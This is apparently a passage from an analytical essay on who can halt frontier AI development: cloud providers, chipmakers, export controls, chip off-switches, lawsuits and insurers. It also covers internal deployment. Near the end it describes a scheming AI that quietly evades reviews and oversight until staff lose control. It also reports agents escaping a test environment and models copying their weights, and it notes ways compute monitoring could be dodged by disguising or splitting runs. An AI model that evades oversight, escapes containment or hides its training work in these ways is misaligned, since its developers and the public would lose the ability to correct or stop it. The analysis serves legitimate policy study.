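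Nvidia designs most AI chips. If it refused to serve a developer, the developer would miss its next deliveries but could keep using the chips it already had. Nvidia also has more serious competition than it did in 2024. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which provide around three quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Other developers can use TPUs too, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026. Nvidia could probably delay a developer with access to TPUs, but not stop it.

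Only the cloud provider, at the end of the supply chain, can easily stop a model that is already running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, because providers control the hardware physically and through software, and already cut off customers who break their rules. Doing so could take minutes, and would stop training, research, internal use and sales on those machines at the same time.

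A developer cut off by its suppliers would still have the weights if it kept a copy elsewhere, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Large developers also spread their work over several clouds, so one provider's refusal removes only part of their compute. To cut a developer off completely, all its providers would have to refuse together, and competitors who agree on a boycott may break antitrust law. If a developer has published the weights, no supplier can stop every copy. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Cutting off its developer now would not affect anyone who has already downloaded the model.

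A government can act through any of these companies, but having a factory or head office on its territory does not by itself give it control. Liu and Turobov (2026) give this warning in *AI supply chain country report*, which compares 47 countries and territories. Vietnam, for example, hosts four kinds of activity in the AI supply chain, but its own firms carry out only one. The United States has the longest reach, partly because its export rules extend to products made abroad with American technology. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

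### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who its customer is, which chips the customer rents, and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. It measures power use and network traffic to maintain its machines, and some providers also record how busy each chip is. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, so they can tell how much computing a customer is doing, and often what kind, but not its purpose or results.

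Suppose a developer rents 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Heim and colleagues calculate that this is about enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply. If the developer uses all the chips for a single training run, they stay almost constantly busy, exchange data in regular patterns, and send little to the outside world. The cloud provider can recognise such a run while it is happening and stop it.

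In another case, the developer divides the same chips into 60 groups of 1,000, and each group runs ten nine-day experiments in a row. The bill and the total amount of computing are the same, but the provider now sees 600 medium-sized jobs. One may test a safety technique and another a training method that would halve the cost of building the next model. The provider can't tell which is which, and doesn't learn whether either worked.

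Developers seem to spend much more on work like the second case. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A provider that looked only for those final runs would have missed about nine tenths of the spending. Research by AI agents would probably be even harder to recognise, because running a model for thousands of agents uses chips in much the same way as running it for thousands of customers.

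Better monitoring would help somewhat. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, in tidier conditions than those in a real data centre. Even one mistake in 20 may be too many if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A developer could also disguise a training run, which would slow it somewhat, or split it between several providers. Heim and colleagues suggest watching the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total, so that a provider can notice when it is hosting part of a divided run. They also hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove what they are running without revealing their code.

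### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from part of the Israeli military is a useful test because the customer was powerful and the work was secret. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

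Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, including records of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. So it already had some of the evidence, but it learned from journalists what the storage was for and then took seven weeks to act. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

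The data reportedly amounted to as much as 8,000 terabytes. The weights of a model with three trillion parameters would take up about six terabytes in a common format, so a developer with seven weeks' warning could easily move them. It would have much more trouble finding enough chips to keep working. Withdrawing compute would therefore hurt a frontier developer more than withdrawing storage hurt the Israeli unit. But the provider would still need to know that something was wrong, and to act without giving much warning.

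### The US rule on remote access

American export rules had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

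The rule applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers the covered chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, about 1% of the 60,000 chips in the example above. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. Operators also need a licence to switch chips bought for an American customer to a Chinese one. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

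The first reports suggest that the rule could seriously slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans of Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer. If Moonshot loses all access to overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. The rule could also delay the next flagship model from its rival Z.ai, which had been planned for November, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

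These were forecasts from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect. Z.ai's delay was also partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the government and American rivals, so it will be hard to measure the rule's own effect.

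Even in Moonshot's worst case, the company keeps releasing models at up to half its old pace. Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use chips more efficiently. In November Z.ai released a model with 750 billion parameters, which it says matches models with two to three trillion. Enforcement will also be difficult because a customer can rent through someone else. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company named Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba.

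The rule also leaves the chips in place. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are already sounding out American clients to replace their Chinese ones. Export controls may therefore preserve an American lead, which could give US developers more room to slow down. But if those developers rent the spare chips to go faster, the takeoff as a whole may not slow much.

### Whether suppliers would refuse

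Many suppliers are also investors in the developers they supply, so stopping one would lose them money on both sales and investments. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, and Microsoft is one in OpenAI. Parekh reports that in November 2026 TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million in each of the two developers. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees such stakes as hedges that let a technology company profit from someone else's AI if its own falls behind.

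The orders are large enough to matter even to the biggest suppliers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $46 billion that quarter, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia* (Parekh, 2026). Several suppliers shared Anthropic's spending, but few would give up their share without a very good reason.

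Some suppliers are also competitors. Google rents compute to Anthropic while developing Gemini, and Anthropic is the largest customer of SpaceX's AI business, which develops Grok. A competitor has less to lose from stopping a customer's work, and may gain from it. But it is hard to know whether a competitor that does this is acting out of concern for safety. Elon Musk could cut off Anthropic's SpaceX compute and give a safety reason, and his own models would benefit whether or not the reason was true.

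Suppliers have so far done more to keep frontier development going than to stop it. Microsoft's offer of jobs and compute helped OpenAI's staff defeat their board in 2023. Amazon came closest to stopping a developer when its report on Claude Fable 5 prompted the export controls of June 2026. But the government imposed those controls, and anyone with access to the model could have done the same tests without running Anthropic's data centres.

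A law could require providers to refuse service in some cases. Heim and colleagues propose that providers withhold compute for very large training runs until a developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. Providers could also write safety conditions into their contracts, so that a customer who broke them could not easily object to being cut off. If every provider had the same duty, none would lose business to a less careful one. This seems a more plausible role for suppliers than acting on their own judgement, because officials would decide when to stop a developer and providers would carry out the decision.

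### Developers' own chips

Cloud suppliers are less able to stop a developer when the developer and the provider are the same company. Google, Meta and SpaceX own data centres, so nobody else can simply close their accounts. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal compute, but the company would then be reporting on itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware too. A developer that keeps its own chips in its own building doesn't need a cloud company's permission, although it still needs electricity and new chips.

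If suppliers refused to sell new chips, developers would still have a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could put all of them on one job, it could finish the 60,000-chip, 90-day training run in about three days, though it would not do this because it needs the chips for customers and research.

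A halt to chip production would still slow AI development considerably over time. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the growth of the total stock, so if production stopped today, the world would have half as much compute in seven months as it would otherwise have had, and about a quarter as much in 14 months. Frontier developers could partly make up for this by buying or renting chips from others, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to them. They could also keep improving their algorithms. The halt would therefore restrict large training runs well before it restricted research that needs less compute, and it would not stop existing models.

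### A built-in off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, wants to prepare a way to stop those models as well. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let countries monitor frontier AI and halt it on demand. MIRI also wants an international halt at some point, possibly lasting decades, but argues that even people who oppose a halt now should want the ability to impose one. It admits that the machinery would be difficult to build.

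Part of the switch could be inside the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss several possibilities, though they disagree among themselves about which are desirable, and some need fundamental research:

- **Limits on networking.** Manufacturers restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Small jobs still work, but a huge training run becomes impractical.
- **Remote enforcement.** An authority can disable or restrict chips from a distance. In one design, a chip needs a digital licence that expires regularly, and it slows down or stops if nobody renews the licence. This could stop a running model.
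- **Control by several parties.** A risky training run can start only if several parties, such as the developer and one or more governments, each approve it with a digital key.

Existing chips would mostly lack these mechanisms, but rapid growth makes this less of a problem. If every new chip had an off switch and the stock continued to double every seven months, half of the world's compute would have one after seven months and three quarters after 14. The old chips would remain a large loophole, since they trained today's frontier models. Designing and testing the mechanism would also delay the start of those seven months.

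In August 2025, Nvidia argued against kill switches, saying they would help hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips without them, but the objection is serious. Anyone who stole the means to disable chips remotely could shut down hospitals and banks that rely on AI. Foreign customers may also not want chips that the US government can turn off.

Officials could also misuse the switch legally. The Pentagon could have made a much stronger threat in its dispute with Anthropic if it had been able to disable the company's chips. Requiring several keys would make it harder for one government to permit a dangerous training run alone, but would also give every keyholder a veto. The United States and China, for example, would each have to let the other block its largest training runs.

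## The view that courts and insurers set the limits

Anyone harmed by a developer can sue it under existing law, and insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover without new legislation. Lawsuits and insurers can make a risky choice expensive for any developer, whether it rents or owns its chips and however many votes its founders hold. A judge can also order a company to hand over documents or stop what it is doing, and executives who disobey risk fines and jail for contempt.

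The economic argument is that liability puts a price on risk. A regulator has to work out which precautions are good enough, usually with less information than the company has. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to work this out itself before it trains or releases anything, and an insurer that covers part of the cost has a reason to check.

### Injunctions, evidence and damages

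An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Injunctions can apply at any decision point, since a judge can forbid a training run as well as a sale. Trials often take years, so preliminary injunctions, which preserve the status quo until trial, matter most during a takeoff. To get one in federal court, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win and that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court rejected a looser test under which a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. Requiring likely harm is a poor fit for AI catastrophes, which may be worth a great deal of effort to prevent even if each one is unlikely.

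California's own courts are more flexible, especially when a public official sues. They weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending. If a public body sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Public bodies also don't have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Private groups usually do, and few charities could afford a bond that covered even a week of a frontier developer's revenue.

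A court's second tool is discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery is best at uncovering decisions no outsider saw, such as the start of internal use, a new permission for a model, or the response to an incident. But it uncovers them late. In October 2025, nearly two years after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Judges also often keep trade secrets sealed, so the opposing lawyers may learn much more than the public.

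An order to preserve evidence works faster. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A similar order covering the logs of AI agents inside a developer would at least preserve the evidence until someone had the right to read it.

Damages make a company pay for harm after the fact. They apply most directly to external release, because customers and strangers can then get hurt and sue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a typical case, in which the plaintiff wants punitive damages and an injunction to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy. Damages can affect earlier decisions only if the company expects to pay them.

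How much a developer expects to pay for harm depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the best available precautions still leave a serious risk, negligence law gives the developer a reason to take those precautions but no reason to reconsider whether to train the model at all. Strict liability gives it a reason to do both.

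Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relies on this law in its September suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The group says the attack broke California's computer crime law, and it wants a court order against further hacking by OpenAI's agents, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

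### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important case so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business arm in San Francisco Superior Court over the same attack. His main claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how well it contained and monitored its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

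California Attorney General Bonta is challenging how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments, failed to follow its own internal policies, and overlooked signs that its agents had escaped. If Bonta wins, a judge could tell a frontier developer how to run its internal experiments, which no state law yet lets an official do.

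Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what the state wants:

- orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and to end the nuisance
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits from the violations

The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the state also alleges deception, and a court can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, the courts counted hundreds of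 thousands of misleading communications, and the penalties came to $302 million after an appeal. OpenAI could afford even that, so the orders probably matter more than the penalties.

The case also shows how hard it is to make a company hand over documents. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. By his account, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He sued less than seven weeks later. Still, the investigation produced a count of more than 80 incidents, when OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. In a lawsuit, a judge can punish OpenAI for refusing, although OpenAI can contest each request.

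OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit seems to single OpenAI out. The company says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case is less than three weeks old, and California still has to prove its allegations.

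### Suits that ask for a halt

Other plaintiffs have asked judges to stop the training of new models. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, on ten counts including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state wants damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In September, it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

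That motion was still pending in mid-November, but OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. This is the best evidence that a lawsuit can halt training before any judge rules, but it is not conclusive, because the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's own test results had given it other reasons to pause. A company facing such a motion also has a tactical reason to announce a voluntary pause, since doing so makes an injunction look less necessary. Unlike a company under a court order, OpenAI can decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to start again.

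On 12 November, four non-profits made a much broader request, asking a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They say that recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence are unlawful business practices. As evidence, they cite the executives' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Suing all five companies together partly answers the objection that a pause by one only helps its rivals, although Chinese developers would be free to continue.

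The non-profits face difficult legal obstacles. A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats these models pose. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one may succeed. A bigger problem is that California judges can decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to set complex economic policy. Deciding whether five of the largest AI developers may continue their main line of work seems a very clear example of setting such policy.

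Courts can also stop companies from slowing down. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, covered by CBS News, in which the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. If the plaintiffs won, a judge could forbid the kind of joint pause that many safety advocates want. Judges apply the law a plaintiff brings to them, and antitrust law generally favours competition.

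### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman tested whether a court could change a developer's structure. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, argued that Altman and the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. He asked a federal judge to block OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business until the trial. In March 2025 the judge refused because he had not shown that he was likely enough to win, but she offered him an early trial. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation that October. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit, in which Musk sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

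The new structure was more than six months old by the time of the verdict. The court neither prevented nor reversed the change, and because Musk lost, the judge did not have to decide how much of it she could have undone. An award as large as he wanted might have restrained OpenAI more than any safety order, by taking away money for compute. But courts can't choose who sues, and Musk, who owns a rival developer, would have gained from that restraint whether or not it improved safety.

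The threat of a lawsuit by the state attorneys general changed OpenAI's structure without a trial, while an actual lawsuit failed to change it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta credits a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiation for the concessions his office won.

### How an insurer could regulate a developer

Insurers have regulated dangerous technology before. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and in 1866 businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured. An owner who wanted a policy had to keep the boiler in good condition, and the insurer made money by preventing explosions.

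An AI insurer could similarly refuse to pay for an incident unless the developer had tested its agents in an isolated environment. It could send auditors before issuing a policy and again before a major release. It could also charge less to a company that kept a person in charge of its agents' permissions, and refuse to cover one that didn't. Some of these conditions would apply to internal use and permissions, the decision points that outsiders find hardest to see. The insurer could learn about them because an applicant has to answer its questions truthfully or risk losing cover.

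Insurers would have trouble keeping up with new models, because companies usually renew liability insurance once a year and a frontier developer may train several generations of models in that time. An insurer could require notice of each new model, but it would then need, as a regulator would, staff who could assess one quickly.

An insurer's refusal also has little force unless the law requires insurance for the activity. Most places require drivers to have it, but no law requires a frontier developer to insure itself against catastrophe. After its November share sales, Anthropic has enough money to do without a policy if it dislikes the conditions. Legislators could make insurance compulsory, but the insurers' influence would then depend on new legislation.

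### What insurers have done so far

Insurers have mostly tried to avoid AI risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the American insurance industry, has included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An insurer that adds the broadest of them to a general liability policy will not pay for injuries, property damage or defamation that arise from generative AI. For other kinds of policy, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use or development of AI.

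Berkley's wording also applies to policies that protect directors and officers when someone sues them personally. This might influence a developer more than any exclusion from its general policy. A company with billions in cash can pay its own claims, but an outside director who earns a modest fee may not want to approve a risky model without insurance.

The main reason for caution is that AI failures may be correlated. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in late 2025 that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. If the same model runs in thousands of businesses, one flaw can lead to claims from all of them, and an insurer can't rely on most of its customers going without a claim that year.

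Some insurers do sell AI policies. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered AI products that fail to perform as promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, started selling similar cover with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. That year, a start-up named the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, which is close to the boiler model. But these policies mainly serve businesses that use AI or build products with it. They could improve how thousands of companies deploy agents without affecting a frontier developer's decision to train its next model.

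Frontier developers rely largely on their own money to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for these risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive can organise how claims are paid, but it is a weak check on its owner. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, five times the most that OpenAI was reported to have in cover. No outside insurer seems to have enough at stake in either company to tell it what to do.

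### The gap between the harm and the bill

Even an insurer with a large stake would have a financial incentive to prevent only the part of a catastrophe that its policy covers. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's work has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm.

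Now suppose that a precaution costs $100 million a year and halves the risk. It saves the world an expected $500 million a year, so it is worth having, but it saves the insurer only $5 million. An insurer that considered only its own losses would not insist on the precaution or pay for it.

The developer's owners have more to lose than the insurer. If the company could pay another $190 billion before it went bankrupt, it and its insurer would together bear 20% of the harm, and the precaution would save them $100 million a year, just enough to cover its cost. A poorer developer would have less reason to take the precaution. This calculation also assumes that everyone knows the chance of disaster. Insurers normally estimate such chances from past claims, and there are none for a loss of control over superintelligent AI.

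Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited claims, and private insurers could offer only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million in government funds and capped total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. A government study from the same year put the property damage from a worst-case accident at up to $7 billion. The cap was 8% of that estimate, and the private insurers' share was less than 1%, about the same as in the AI example.

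Congress has since moved most of the cost onto the industry. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. That total is still far below the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government puts at well over $100 billion.

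The shared payment could be useful for AI. Each nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, so it has a financial reason to want its competitors to work carefully. The five leading AI developers understand each other's methods better than most officials do, and a similar rule would encourage them to demand evidence of safety from one another. A cap without such a rule would mostly subsidise risk. The precedent also supports the case for insurers less than it might appear to, because reactors have always needed a government licence as well.

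### Whether liability comes early enough

Critics object that courts and insurers act slowly and after the harm is done. Musk's federal case took about 21 months from filing to verdict, even with an early trial. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about fortyfold in that time. Public nuisance cases can take much longer. Local governments in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled only in 2019. Many people expect the whole takeoff to take much less than 19 years.

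Supporters reply that companies respond to lawsuits before a verdict. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about five weeks later, without a court order, the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI's pause after Florida's motion may be a more important example, since it affected training. Companies also take legal advice before they launch a product, so liability probably prevents some harm without anyone filing a suit.

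This reply is convincing for harms that a company can survive and a plaintiff can trace, such as a hacked business or a dangerous chatbot, but much less so for a takeoff. An engineer who gives a model one more permission may do no harm that anyone could sue over, even if the permission helps to build a more dangerous successor. A company that expects either to win the race or to fail will not worry much about a judgment several years away, and there would be no trial if AI killed most of humanity.

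In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution, charging companies for catastrophes their mistakes could have caused. Suppose an escaped agent does $50 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same mistake had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected catastrophic harm was $100 million. Under Weil's approach, a court could add that amount as punitive damages, so the company would pay $150 million in total. Companies would then pay for extreme risks before a catastrophe left nobody able to pay or collect damages.

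To award punitive damages for the risk of a disaster that did not happen, courts would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and expert witnesses would argue about that at length. California also allows punitive damages only where a defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and an honest developer that took a reckless risk might have done none of these. Legislators would probably have to change that rule before courts could award such damages.

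## How internal deployment moves decisions out of view

Regulators, cloud providers, courts and insurers all have trouble acting during the weeks or months when only a developer's own staff can use a model. They can react to a release because it is public, but they usually hear about internal deployment afterwards, if at all.

The most common definition of internal deployment is making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by the work a model does inside the company, such as AI research, evaluations or generating training data. The second definition suits a takeoff better, because a model can be on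 sale to the public while also rewriting its developer's training code.

### Why the best models work inside first

A developer has each model before anyone else can use it, so some gap between internal and public models is unavoidable. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, which imitates voices, to itself for over a year. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites METR's estimate that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

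Commercial incentives could widen that gap. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so Stix and colleagues expect that a model able to do AI research may eventually be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. Selling the model would also let rivals use it. So far developers have kept selling strong models, partly because they need the revenue to pay for compute. Safety concerns can also widen the gap, as they did when Anthropic paused general releases in November.

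Staff often use a different version of a model than customers do. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and usage limits. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. One good reason for this is that researchers can't measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing. But safeguards also tend to make a model less capable, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to loosen them.

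Internal and customer-facing systems differ even more in their permissions. A customer's chatbot can't change the developer's production systems, but an internal research agent may be able to read and change private code, start training runs and instruct other models. In 2025 Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of which permissions developers granted. Anthropic has since described giving Claude access to a computing cluster to find a fault, so at least some of what Stix and colleagues imagined now happens.

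### From staff tool to builder of the successor

Before staff first use a new model, executives and safety staff decide which safeguards to apply and whether to give access to the whole company, selected teams or a few leaders. Limiting access to a small group makes theft and misuse less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could object to how the company uses the model. Outsiders normally see no sign of staff use on the day it begins. They know about Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview only because the company described it in the system card weeks later.

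When a company uses a model as a research assistant, engineers and team leads decide, mostly one small piece at a time, what it may read, change and run, and how long it may work before a person checks the results. In 2025 the best practice was for a human engineer to approve AI-written code before it went into the company's codebase, but Stix and colleagues expected there to be too much code for reviewers to keep up with. A team that starts approving changes without reading them has made an important decision, probably without recording it as one. Outsiders may see a statistic, such as Anthropic's figure that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code, but it doesn't show how much of that code a person read.

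**As a contributor to its successor**, the model generates training data, designs experiments or looks after the next training run. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for later versions of Codex. The main decision is which of the model's changes can enter the training pipeline without expert review. Research managers should make that decision, but if the model already has the necessary permissions, work can continue without anyone making it. A cloud provider can see that its chips are busy, but this looks no different from the month before. Most other outsiders see nothing until the company announces the successor. They can then test the new model, but can no longer influence how the old one helped to build it.

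### Why checks at release come too late

METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objected to safety policies that concentrated on testing models just before release. That approach works for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone buys it, because thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developer never intended. A model with such goals could sabotage research or copy its weights to computers outside the company's control.

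METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than use. If a company withdraws a model from customers or staff, the risks from their use end, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, improve security before building stronger models, and test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview at about the point METR asked for.

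Stix and colleagues separate two dangers that call for different remedies. One is loss of control, where they worry most about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. In their example, a company tells a system to improve AI research, and it soon cuts the cost of training by two thirds. The developers are impressed and give it more resources and less supervision. Ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its instructions then slow it down. Each time it quietly gets around one of these, it progresses faster and training rewards it, so evasion becomes a habit. Eventually the system has access to so much of the company's computing, and to its own successors, that staff can't easily take back control.

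The example is invented, and it depends on staff missing a long series of warnings. When Stix and colleagues wrote it, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming in controlled tests. The scenario has become somewhat more plausible since OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated evaluation in July 2026, although that attack does not show that they were pursuing a long-term plan.

The other danger is that people secretly gather power using an AI that does exactly what they want. Suppose an executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to a system better than human experts at persuasion, strategy and hacking. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, but this group would need far fewer. Outsiders also watch for new data centres as a sign of rapid progress, but a company that improved its AI mainly through better software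 might not need new ones.

Close supervision inside the company could prevent a loss of control, because almost everyone there wants to avoid one. It would do much less against leaders seeking power, since they would be in charge of the supervision. Limiting access to a few trusted people could make this second danger worse. To address both dangers, Apollo recommends tests for scheming before internal use, a team to supervise that use day to day, a separate oversight board, and reports to selected government agencies before internal deployment begins. But these recommendations are addressed to the companies, and leaders who wanted to gather power in secret would be the least likely to adopt them.

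### Three gaps in the law

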